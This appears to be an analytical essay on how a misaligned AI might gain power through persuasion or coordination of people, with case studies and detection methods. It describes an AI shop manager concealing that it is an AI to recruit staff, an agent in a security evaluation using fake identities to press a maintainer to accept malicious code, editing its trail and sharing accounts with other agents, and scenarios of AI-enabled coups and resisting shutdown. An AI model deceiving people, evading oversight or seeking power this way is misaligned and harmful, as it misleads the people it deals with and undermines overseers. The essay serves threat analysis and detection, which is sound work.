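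Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes. It offered some applicants work after a single call. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports three hires and includes an interview with one who had worked there part-time from the start.

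Luna offered them an ordinary job. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so applicants didn't have to trust an AI to pay their wages. The lab's backing gave them the same assurance that escrow gives workers on the marketplace.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. When one remarked that its camera was off, it replied that it was an AI and had no face. Luna said it left this out of the job listing because it would "likely deter good applicants", according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. By this account, Luna expected that some people would value the job less if they knew their boss was an AI, and that they would be easier to recruit if they found out later. The explanation is weak evidence of Luna's actual reason, because a language model can produce a plausible one afterwards.

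It is hard to say whether this was persuasion. Applicants assumed that a human ran the shop, much as a technician makes ordinary assumptions about an unnamed client, and Luna didn't tell them so. But Luna's own explanation shows that it could foresee the assumption and expected to benefit from it, which is close to deception. It may also have overestimated how much honesty would put applicants off. Few applicants in the Philippine interview experiment quit when the interviewer was an AI, although they weren't going to work for it.

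### Keeping the shop open

Once it had staff, Luna had to coordinate their work with everything else in the shop. It ordered the stock, set the prices, planned the shifts and watched the security cameras. The employees received packages and filled the shelves, according to Moneywise. Customers paid by picking up an old-fashioned telephone and telling Luna what they were buying.

The day after opening, Luna lost the staff rota, one of the simplest tools for organising people, and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. Luna also tried to hire a painter for the shopfront but chose one in Afghanistan. It did commission a mural and arrange the installation of a security system.

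In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division of Beth Israel Deaconess hospital tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty was willing to help but could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it, so persuasion would have made no difference. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to get two mugs, which arrived broken.

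This looks like a failure of coordination between Luna and one worker. Luna's employees depended on each other very little, since a Tuesday shift is worth about the same to the shop no matter who works on Wednesday. The shop as a whole was more interdependent. The painter and the muralist could have come in different months, but the shop needed both stock and staff at the same time to open.

Some of these failures may be easy to fix. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Andon Labs blames many of Luna's mistakes on poor memory, as information drops out of the text the model is working from. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, and it lost money. In a second phase, they gave it a newer model, a customer database and inventory tools, and most of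 the loss-making weeks disappeared.

Claudius was also too easily persuaded, which might be harder to fix. Anthropic's employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and even after the upgrade Anthropic found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. An AI that organises people also has to resist being persuaded by them, since a recruit who wants higher pay for less work has a reason to try.

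### Seventeen late arrivals

One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. According to IBTimes UK, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after the lab asked it to think harder about whether the person suited the job. Lab staff reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee themselves, because Luna thought this was best done in a conversation.

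Andon Labs announced this in August 2026 as the first time, as far as it knew, that an AI boss had fired a human. That description is generous, because the AI needed two questions from the lab to reach the decision and a human to deliver it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose and admits that reporters who cover it are playing along. The lab does gain from a striking story, but it also concedes, in an account quoted by Pirate Wires, that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

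Reports disagree about how lenient Luna had been. The Next Web says Luna had spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from a German trade website, reports 27 late arrivals that drew no warning. The two may cover different employees or periods. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, promises that Luna would work with a struggling employee before considering dismissal, which fits either version.

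Andon Labs also replayed the situation with seven leading models and reported that most would have made the same decision. If the replays included the lab's questions, they mainly show that models agree when asked whether someone who is nearly always late should keep the job.

Catching careless work keeps a paid worker careful only if the organiser responds to it. Luna could find out when the shop opened, but it seldom acted on what it found. In July an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue". Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity".

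A misaligned AI might be much stricter. Petersson likes that Luna is friendly to the staff, but etailment reports that he also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit.

The shop has not yet made a profit. After five months its bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, and at that rate the rest would last about eight more months. Its revenue of about $20,000 only roughly matched what Andon Labs paid Anthropic to run Luna. An AI that relied on a business like this to pay its recruits would soon lose them.

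Luna's authority to give employees instructions, such as their rota, also came from their legal employer, which appointed it as their manager. The lab has stepped in several times when Luna overlooked labour law. Andon Market therefore shows an AI using an organisation's power to hire and direct people with its permission. It provides little evidence about whether an AI could gain such authority by itself.

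### A maintainer who refused

In the second episode, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents' hacking ability with a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against misuse were switched off. Nobody told the agents to recruit or deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

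Seventeen of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, included at least one unsanctioned action. But one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and not all of them were aimed at persuading people.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to other people. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in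 a secure, isolated environment.

This is the clearest attempt at persuasion among the three cases. The agent relied on false beliefs and, as far as AISI reports, offered no payment. It needed only one approval, which the maintainer could have given alone. If the maintainer had agreed, they would have been an unwitting recruit doing an ordinary part of their job.

To an outsider, however, the attempt could easily have looked like coordination, because one agent controlled several accounts that seemed to belong to different people who wanted the same change.

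The false supporters may have failed because the maintainer didn't have to rely on them. The maintainer could read the code, which was malicious no matter how many people asked for it. A politician whose AI casts suspicion on a longtime adviser has nothing as definite to check. Even so, AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. One refusal is too little evidence to estimate how often other maintainers would refuse.

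The tests also showed real coordination, but between AI agents. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. Neither "persuasion-led" nor "coordination-led" covers this, because both labels describe what an AI does with people.

It is also unclear what the agent thought it was doing. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. The mistake only partly explains the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. In a passage of its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was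 acting on real people. If the model took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, the episode is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive people, but the maintainer faced the same false identities either way.

Nearly all of this comes from AISI. Scientific American says AISI declined its interview requests. AISI plans to have METR carry out an independent review.

### A campaign to keep a chatbot

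In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some campaigned on social media with the hashtag #Keep4o. This time people had approached the AI, and it had given them conversation and help with their work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes users' comments in Japanese and English. One user felt they had lost a companion, and another complained that the new model struggled with reasoning.

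Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found the same mixture in users' posts. Some people had built the model into their professional work and others had formed a bond with it. Lai concluded that taking away users' choice of model was a key trigger that turned individual grievances into a collective protest about rights.

A fairly small share of the campaigners' posts were about organising. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the movement's posts by theme and assigned 6,262, or 10.91 percent, to collective action, such as circulating petitions and keeping public attention on the issue, implying a total of about 57,400 classified posts. Another 30.19 percent were about users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI. These are shares of posts rather than of people, and one devoted campaigner can write hundreds of posts.

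The protest had some effect. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 the company announced that it would also end outside software's access to the model, starting that February.

The same paper cites a researcher who warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model neither sought it nor knew that anyone planned to retire it. If developers train a chatbot on what users like, it may become warm and agreeable, and users may grow attached to it and will then object when it disappears.

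People seem to have organised this campaign themselves. The protest followed OpenAI's decision, and the users had obvious reasons of their own to want the model back. But their public posts are poor evidence of what the chatbot told them in private. Researchers with access to the conversations could check whether GPT-4o raised its own retirement or suggested campaigning before the user did. If it suggested a petition after a user asked how to save it, that would be much weaker evidence that it prompted the campaign, since a helpful chatbot would probably suggest the same to someone who wanted to save a library.

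Persuasion may not have created the attachment. A chatbot that comforts someone every evening provides a real benefit, much like the comradeship on Barnard's list of inducements. A user who fights to keep that benefit may not have changed their mind about anything. But if the chatbot won their loyalty by claiming feelings it didn't have, that part would be persuasion.

The campaign involved some coordination. Posts under a shared name let supporters see one another, which helps to create common knowledge, and a petition with one signature has little effect. But people could still sign separately, as they do when they vote. Many people came to see an AI's removal as a loss, which resembles the outcome that the AI Toddler Shoggoth planned for, but the evidence does not show that GPT-4o had a plan.

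### No bid for power

Both definitions describe a bid for power, but none of these episodes shows an AI building an organisation to gain power. Andon Labs asked Luna to make a profit, AISI asked its agents to solve a challenge, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o was pursuing a goal. Here, "persuasion-led" and "coordination-led" can only describe how the AI got people to act, or how it would have done so.

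| Episode | People the AI approached | Action it needed from people | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | About 20 applicants, plus tradespeople | Regular shifts by two or three employees | Coordination |
| The open-source project | One maintainer pressed to approve, and others by direct message | One approval | Persuasion |
| #Keep4o | None known, as users came to it | None known | Neither |

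The missing motive matters more in some cases than in others. An AI with hidden aims could hire shop staff just as Luna did, and the staff might notice no difference until it gave them an order unrelated to the shop. The false identities would have been serious whatever the agent wanted. In GPT-4o's case, whether there was a strategy at all depends on the motive.

These episodes are also a poor sample of what AI agents do with people. One became known because a startup wanted publicity and another because the participants campaigned in public. AISI discovered the third only when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, three days after the behaviour began. An agent that quietly got its approval, or hired someone who never wondered about the work, might have gone unnoticed. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

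## Is the number of people approached a better dividing line?

If nearly every strategy that works through people involves some persuasion, it might be simpler to sort strategies by reach, the number of people they approach. Luna interviewed about 20 applicants for its shop, while the agent in AISI's tests pressed one maintainer to approve its code. Anyone with the records can count these people, but judging how far either AI relied on persuasion, or how much its recruits depended on one another, is much harder.

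### The case for counting

An observer can classify strategies by the number of people approached without knowing what a recruit believes or whether pay or conviction moved them. A bribe, a threat and a speech all count as approaches. This avoids most disputes about what persuasion is, including whether to treat a false promise of payment as payment or as deception.

Reach also seems to sort some of the published scenarios correctly. Toddler Shoggoth, the AI that builds a popular movement against its own shutdown, has to address millions of people, while Karnofsky's AIs need only enough allies to rent servers and hold property. A supporter of reach could say that people had this difference in mind all along, associating "persuasion" with propaganda for a mass audience and "coordination" with a few carefully chosen accomplices.

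The number of people approached also matters for defence. An AI that wants to address millions of people needs a channel that reaches them, such as a social network or a popular chatbot, and a government can list those channels. An AI that wants to approach six people could use almost any channel, so it would probably make more sense to warn and protect the people the AI is likely to choose.

The plot against the politician's adviser fits this scheme badly. Its main target is one politician, so sorting plans by the number of people approached groups it with the secret warehouse rather than the mass movement. But a supporter of the scheme could accept that result and say that both are small, targeted operations, which the older labels were wrong to separate. The dispute is therefore about whether an observer can learn anything useful about how a plan works from the number of people approached.

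### Contacted, convinced and needed

"The number of people" can mean how many people an AI contacts, how many it convinces, or how many must act for its plan to work. The table gives all three numbers for four invented plans. It counts people as convinced only if the AI persuaded them in the narrow sense.

| Plan | Contacted | Convinced | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade one official to cancel one inspection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
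| Offer work to 5,000 technicians, hire 20, and persuade the manager who holds the lease | 5,001 | 1 | 21 |
| Talk to a million voters and change one vote in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Persuade the head of a company with 3,000 staff to change its plans | 1 | 1 | Up to 3,001 |

The voters' plan assumes a lead of just under 20,000 votes, since each vote that switches sides narrows it by two.

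An AI can contact many more people than it needs, as in the warehouse plan, or far fewer, as in the company plan. The company's staff do most of the work in that plan, but the AI never speaks to them, and they may notice only that their instructions have changed.

The number of people contacted is also the easiest of the three to change. If the AI raised the technicians' pay, it might fill the same 20 jobs by writing to 500 people, about 90% fewer. The 20 technicians would still install the same servers for the same manager. But in the voters' plan, talking to 100,000 people instead of a million would change only 1,000 votes and lose the election.

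Reach has to mean the number of people contacted, because that is the number an outsider might be able to count. But a plan's difficulty depends more on the number of people it needs.

### How many supporters does power require?

Political scientists have a theory of that last number, at least for governments. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few powerful people.

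The size of the coalition affects how a leader can best reward it. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could be divided among supporters or spent on a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If the leader needs 10 supporters, each can get $100 and will prefer the private payment. If the leader needs 100, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them.

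The size of the selectorate matters for a different reason, since it affects how far deserters can rely on a challenger's promises. A challenger may promise a place in his coalition to anyone who deserts the leader, but once in power he can choose other people. If he needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, a deserter has only a 1 in 100 chance of a lasting place. With a selectorate of 20, the chance is 1 in 2.

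This lets a leader with a large selectorate pay supporters less. Suppose that each supporter cares about this year and the next five, that the challenger can offer at most $100 now, and that both rivals would pay their coalition the same amount, p, in later years. If W is the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate, the supporter stays loyal when

6p ≥ 100 + 5p × W/S

The leader has to pay each of the 10 supporters about $17 a year with a selectorate of 1,000, and about $29 with a selectorate of 20. Keeping supporters therefore costs less when more people could take their places. A recruit in a secret plan has other options, such as going to the police, so an AI could not count on a larger pool of potential recruits to lower what it has to pay.

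The theory gives good reason to distinguish the number of supporters needed from the size of the audience. A dictator may broadcast to an entire country yet depend on ten generals. But the number needed doesn't show whether supporters have to organise themselves. In the model, all members of the selectorate choose at the same moment, and a challenger with too few supporters gets nothing, whether he needs ten people or ten million. In practice, ten generals must agree on a day and trust one another to turn up, while ten million voters don't have to, because the law sets the day and officials count the votes.

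Some scholars also question how well the theory describes real governments. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical tests in a later book by the same four political scientists leave out important variables and so give biased results. That criticism doesn't affect the $1,000 example, but it weakens the evidence that coalition size explains as much as the book claims. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the two concepts are useful in dictatorships where no effective rules govern the choice of a new leader. A misaligned AI's bid for power would presumably follow no such rules either, so nobody could look up the size of its winning coalition, and the AI itself might have to guess it.

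The simplest version of the model also gives every member of the selectorate equal weight. In the warehouse plan, the manager who holds the lease matters more than any one technician, so even an accurate count of 21 would not show where the plan is most likely to fail.

### Fewer human supporters

AI could reduce the number of people needed, perhaps drastically. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They note that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person could do these jobs, strikes and civil disobedience might stop working. The new ruler could also replace the people who had supported the coup.

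Their report is mainly about human plotters, but they say its threat models apply largely unchanged to an AI that seizes power for itself. They also point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Autonomous weapons might further reduce the number of soldiers needed.

All this assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and a military that has given them real weapons. It is also about seizing power, which may take far fewer people than running an industrial economy afterwards. Lee's guess that an AI would need tens of millions of workers was about the economy, so he and the coup report could both be right.

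The number of people approached becomes a less useful dividing line if plans need fewer people. Suppose a plan to take over a ministry requires 200 clerks, 50 guards and three officials who must each sign an order. If AI systems replace the clerks and guards, the plan needs only the three officials. If the same happened in other plans, most would involve only a few people, and sorting plans by that number would put nearly all of them in the same group.

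How people work together could also change. The clerks and guards had to be in the building on the same day, but the officials might sign in different weeks without ever meeting. By replacing the people whose jobs depended on one another, the AI would have turned a coordination-led plan into one that depends on persuading, bribing or deceiving three individuals. Someone who recorded only the fall from 253 people to three would miss this change.

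In the coup report's fictional example, the head of a US government AI project has his AI workforce build secret loyalty to him into each new generation of systems, and the military eventually deploys drones and tanks that obey him. The officers who accept these weapons think they are strengthening the armed forces. Nobody has asked them to join a coup, so a count of the people approached would leave them out, even though the plan would fail without them.

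### Few or many, separate or together

Reach and organisation are separate questions, and a plan can combine any answer to one with any answer to the other.

| | People act separately | Their actions depend on one another |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI approaches few people** | One official whom it persuades of one decision | A five-person team with different skills |
| **The AI approaches many people** | Private chatbot conversations that shift many voters | A mass party with branches and officers |

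All four of these cells are plausible, but two would be empty if the number of people approached determined how they worked together. The official resembles the maintainer in AISI's tests, and the five-person team comes from the reader's comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*. Mass parties have existed for more than a century, although no AI has built one.

Strategies in different rows need different amounts of conversation, but the column determines how a strategy fails. Suppose that each person the AI has won over does their part 90 percent of the time. Five officials who can each grant a useful permit will produce 4.5 permits on average, and each refusal means one fewer permit. If a job needs all five people to do their part, its chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

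The gap widens as the number of people grows. A hundred people who act separately will do about 90 useful things, but a plan that needs all hundred has about a 0.003 percent chance of success. Real organisations avoid this by training substitutes. If any five of six people can do the five-person job, the chance of success rises from 59 to about 89 percent. But someone has to organise this by finding the sixth person, teaching them the work and telling them when to step in.

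The same plan can also change rows depending on how the AI recruits. An AI could find its five-person team through friends of friends or by approaching a million strangers. The team would do the same work either way, but the second method would put the plan in the same row as the mass party.

Even if size and organisation can vary independently, they might go together in practice. A secret team has good reason to stay small, and it is easier to influence a million people separately than to give each of them a job that fits the others'. If most real plans involved either a small organised team or many people influenced separately, the number of people approached would be a fair guide to organisation, even though it doesn't define it. There are too few known cases of AI systems recruiting people to tell whether most plans follow this pattern.

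### Private conversations at scale

The number of people approached seemed a natural dividing line partly because a person could once either tell millions much the same thing or answer the individual doubts of a few. Lenin's propagandist, who presented many ideas to a few people, and his agitator, who presented a few ideas to many, both worked within this limit.

Chatbots largely remove it. Adam Fry, who is responsible for OpenAI's consumer products, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, though monthly figures are not comparable with weekly ones. Each of these people can have a conversation that nobody else sees.

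In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) anticipated that a companion chatbot might persuade people by adapting its message to each user, which a company can't do when it films an advertisement with a celebrity. In their example, a chatbot asks its user about a televised political debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. They cite Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its conversations averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine in text conversations between people, though both figures come from the company's own study.

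Burtell and Woodside assumed that persuasion works best when it is personal, citing surveys of shoppers. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personalisation mattered far less than holding a conversation, so an AI may gain little from knowing about each voter.

Some of these conversations are already about politics. Zu (2026) used two language models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million chatbot conversations for *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*. About 3.9 percent of the conversations had political content, and most of that was practical, such as asking for information or help with a document. People rarely argued, tried to persuade anyone or organised anything. If the 3.9 percent share held for ChatGPT and each weekly user had one conversation, there would be about 47 million political conversations a week. This estimate is very rough, because the conversations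 came from public collections and Zu warns against treating them as a sample of all users.

A mass campaign run through one-to-one conversations would reach as many people as television but would not be public. That suits an AI that wants a million separate votes. It would help much less if the AI wanted a million people in the street on the same day, because they would lack common knowledge of the plan.

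Zu also found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election, political messages from American users became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while comparable messages from other countries didn't. Thousands of people changed their behaviour at about the same time because they had all heard the same news. Separate conversations can therefore easily look organised, and the number of people involved and the timing wouldn't show that somebody had coordinated them.

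Chatbots also make it hard to say what counts as approaching someone, because users usually start the conversation. If people who come to the AI don't count, a chatbot that subtly misled a hundred million of them would have approached no one. If every user counts, a chatbot with 1.2 billion users would have approached all of them, even when its plan concerns one official who happens to use it.

It makes sense to count only the people whose conversations serve the plan. To do that, an observer has to know what the plan is and recognise when the AI is pursuing it. Reach was attractive because it seemed to avoid questions about motives and methods, but nobody can measure it here without answering them.

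### A few people as a channel to many

An AI can also influence people it never contacts. In the 1940s and 1950s, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz proposed that the mass media affect most people indirectly, through a "two-step flow" of ideas from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to less active members of the public. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed later research and judged that it had largely confirmed the hypothesis while refining it.

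If this is right, an AI could contact a few opinion leaders and rely on them to pass its message on, so the number of people it approached might greatly understate the size of its audience.

The saving is smaller than it sounds, because opinion leaders in this sense are ordinary people whose friends and neighbours listen to them, not presidents or television presenters. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) notes that classic studies applied the term to anyone who directly influences more than three or four others, while later market research put the figure as high as 14. Even at 14 each, an AI that wanted to influence a million people would need more than 70,000 opinion leaders, which is a minority of the public but far more than a few accomplices.

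The message has to travel through many more steps to get from a handful of people to a million. Watts and Dodds simulated this with a version of Granovetter's threshold model. Each simulated person influences a random set of others, and adopts an idea once a large enough share of the people who influence them have adopted it. The simulation starts with one adopter and runs until nobody else changes. The idea sometimes stops spreading within a step or two and sometimes reaches most of the population.

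Watts and Dodds then compared cascades started by influential people, defined as the top 10 percent by number of people they influence, with cascades started by average people. Under most of the conditions they tried, influential people were only modestly more important. The spread of an idea usually depended on whether enough easily influenced people, who would adopt it after seeing a single contact do so, were connected to one another. If they were, one adopter could set off a cascade through the whole network; otherwise, the idea stayed local.

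Watts and Dodds call their simulation models a simplified and partial picture of reality, and they do not rule out that influential people matter. Whether or not they do, the number of people contacted is a poor predictor of the number eventually affected. One initiator can change almost nobody or almost everybody, depending on a network that the AI may not be able to see.

Burtell and Woodside describe an AI that persuades millions of people directly, instead of persuading some people who then persuade others. Suppose both routes end with the same two million people opposed to shutting down the AI. The AI would have approached two million people on the direct route and perhaps 50 on the other. Classifying by the number of people approached would make these opposite strategies, but both work by changing the beliefs of people who then act separately.

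A cascade can also have different causes. Watts and Dodds designed their model for any choice that becomes more likely as more people make it. People may copy one another because they take popularity as evidence that an idea is true, in which case their beliefs change. They may also wait for others because acting alone is useless, as with the four recruits in the coordination game. The number of adopters could grow the same way in both cases.

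### Campaigns that grow

A dividing line based on reach also requires a rule for when to count. Suppose an AI starts with five recruits, and every recruit brings in one new person each month. After seven months there are 640 people, after eight months 1,280, and after a year more than 20,000. If the line between few and many is 1,000, the strategy changes category in the eighth month, even though the recruits are doing exactly what they did in the seventh.

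A defender of this dividing line could classify the campaign by the number of people it is meant to reach. That would make the label stable, but an AI's intentions are even harder to observe than its methods. Many campaigns also never reach the size their founders intend. Classifying by intended size would have counted each of the short-lived Russian study circles as a mass movement.

Growth can change how a group works. Eight friends can settle things over a meal, while 20,000 people working together need officers, rules and money. Toddler Shoggoth's movement is supposed to acquire administrators as it grows. But these changes come from the new jobs people do for one another, and they needn't happen at any particular size, since an online following of 20,000 might have no officers.

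The main problem with using the number of people approached is that a campaign can cross the cutoff without changing how it works, and vice versa. The arbitrariness of the cutoff is a weaker objection, because the older distinction is also imprecise: both of its definitions rest on the word "mainly".

### Does reach show where evidence will appear?

Even if the number of people an AI approaches doesn't define the two strategies, a defender can still argue that it is the more practical measure. Investigators care about where evidence will turn up, and an AI that approaches more people leaves more witnesses and messages.

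There is a good deal of truth in this. If each person whom an AI approaches reports it with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report from n people is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one person in 1,000 reports being approached, an AI that approaches five people has about a 0.5 percent chance of being reported. At 1,000 people the chance is 63 percent, and at a million a report is almost certain.

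But r depends heavily on what the AI says. A stranger who proposes renting a warehouse under a false name is more memorable than a chatbot that gives a slightly slanted answer about a candidate, and the chatbot's user may have no reason to suspect anything. If each such user had a one-in-a-million chance of complaining, the AI could talk to a million of them and still have a 37 percent chance of drawing no complaints.

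Large numbers also help investigators by making small biases visible. Suppose that a chatbot normally criticises a certain candidate in 2 percent of political conversations, and a hidden campaign raises this to 3 percent. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, an investigator would expect about 300 critical ones instead of 200, and chance would normally move the total by only about 14. The same bias in 50 conversations with one politician would add half a critical conversation on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance. An investigator would need access to the conversations and a reliable estimate of the normal rate. Zu's classifiers show that software can sort conversations on this scale, although they covered only what users wrote, not the chatbots' replies.

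The number of people approached is a better dividing line for predicting how much evidence a strategy will leave, and partly for deciding how to search that evidence. A campaign aimed at millions leaves patterns that statistical analysis can detect, while a plan aimed at one official may leave only a few conversations that somebody has to read closely.

Reach is a much poorer guide to the kind of evidence. The official and the five-person team both involve very few people, but the official's case may leave only conversations and a changed decision. The team must divide up its work and agree on dates, and may have to share money or premises. Among the cases that involve many people, voters who talk privately with a chatbot leave no membership lists, while a mass party can hardly avoid leaving them. An investigator who knew only how many people an AI had approached would have some idea how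 much evidence to expect, but would not know whether it might include records of shared work, such as a lease.

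## Which observable signs still tell the two strategies apart?

A lease on an empty warehouse is probably better evidence of a coordination-led strategy than a clever message is of a persuasion-led one, because organisers send clever messages too. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to decide which of several explanations is more likely. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of a fever, which shows a doctor that someone is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one.

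An indicator is an observable sign that is more likely under one strategy than the other. Its strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one strategy divided by its probability under the other. If 60 percent of coordination-led plans involved a lease and 20 percent of persuasion-led plans did, a lease would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of coordination. Even an alarming sign can't distinguish the strategies if it is equally common in both, because its ratio is 1.

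### Signs that both strategies share

Exceptional skill at persuasion doesn't show which strategy an AI is following, because the AI would need it both to change voters' opinions and to win over the one manager who holds a warehouse lease. The skill comes from training, so the AI would probably have it even with no plan at all.

Tailored messages don't help tell the two strategies apart either. A persuader may adapt an argument to each listener, but an organiser also has to send recruits different messages because they have different jobs. Tailoring might even be slightly more common in coordination-led plans, since a persuader can send everybody the same article.

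Private conversation is weak evidence for either strategy, because it is the normal way to use a chatbot and an organiser that needs secrecy will also avoid public announcements. A message that openly names its other recipients is slightly better evidence of coordination, because it gives them common knowledge, which people persuaded separately wouldn't need. But people also send newsletters and party invitations this way.

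A small number of contacts doesn't separate the strategies either, since it fits both a lone official and a five-person team.

Organisers probably need to persuade people, at least for work that is risky, secret or hard to check. This makes all four signs much weaker evidence against coordination than they would be if organisers could do without persuasion. The signs can still show that an AI is trying to influence people, even when they don't show which strategy it is using.

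### Jobs that fit together

The best sign of coordination is a set of tasks that depend on one another, such as renting a warehouse, buying servers and installing them on the day they arrive. Converts who act separately seldom need to fit their tasks together this way.

Some persuasion campaigns need coordination because they have staff. Lenin's newspaper relied on reporters and distributors who coordinated their work, although part of its purpose was to change readers' minds. Investigators should therefore ask whose actions are supposed to achieve the final aim. If readers are supposed to achieve it by acting separately, coordination among the staff doesn't make the whole strategy coordination-led.

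Investigators can also easily see a pattern that isn't there. Three hundred errands on a hiring website contain about 4.5 million different groups of three, and a determined reader will find some that look like a plot. A better test is to predict what the organiser will need next. If the lease and the servers belong to one plan, the organiser should soon look for someone to improve the warehouse's cooling or internet connection. Heuer recommends choosing such milestones in advance, and a new listing that matched the prediction would be much stronger evidence than a story fitted to old ones.

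American judges have faced a similar problem, because prosecutors sometimes charge people with a single conspiracy when those people may only have dealt with the same criminal. The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Oklahoma, Colorado and four other states, is the only federal appeals court that requires proof of interdependence in conspiracy cases. *Varying Declarations of Interdependence* (Van der Veer, 2011) explains that interdependence, taken literally, means each conspirator relies on the others to achieve their shared goal, but argues that later decisions reduced the requirement to little more than a formality. Under the Tenth Circuit's *Criminal Pattern Jury Instructions*, jurors decide whether the members "intended to act together for their shared mutual benefit".

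Neither version would quite suit someone investigating an AI. Technicians who have never heard of a plan can't intend to further it together, yet their work may still fit together. Van der Veer wants prosecutors to prove that each member's part was essential, so that courts don't convict minor offenders of large conspiracies they barely took part in. But a well-run organisation will have spare people, and if any five of six recruits can do a job, none of the six is essential.

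### Introductions between recruits

An organiser has more reason than a persuader to introduce its recruits to each other, because they may need to trust each other or to know that the others are coming. Some persuaders, such as religious movements, also introduce people, partly because members strengthen each other's beliefs.

People who share only a contact can look like a group. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the contact was Simon Brown, a broker who took a 5 percent commission for obtaining government-backed loans on false applications. Prosecutors charged 32 people with one conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate groups, connected only by their dealings with Brown. The court compared them to the spokes of a wheel with no rim and reversed the convictions under review.

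A chatbot that gives many users the same slanted advice is in much the same position as Brown. Its conversations share a source, a purpose and perhaps some wording, so they may look like one organised effort, but the users aren't doing anything together.

A lack of contact between recruits doesn't rule out coordination. An AI could keep twenty technicians apart and combine their work itself, so that none of them knew the others existed. Evidence that the AI introduced recruits to each other therefore supports coordination more strongly than a lack of such evidence counts against it.

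Even a real introduction may not lead to joint work. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Caldwell* (2009), Michael Caldwell introduced a friend, David Anderson, to his marijuana supplier. After that first meeting, each man dealt with the supplier on his own. Investigators intercepted drug-related calls between the supplier and each of them, but none between the two friends. A jury found a single conspiracy among the three men. The appeal judges disagreed because neither a shared supplier nor an introduction was enough to prove that conspiracy.

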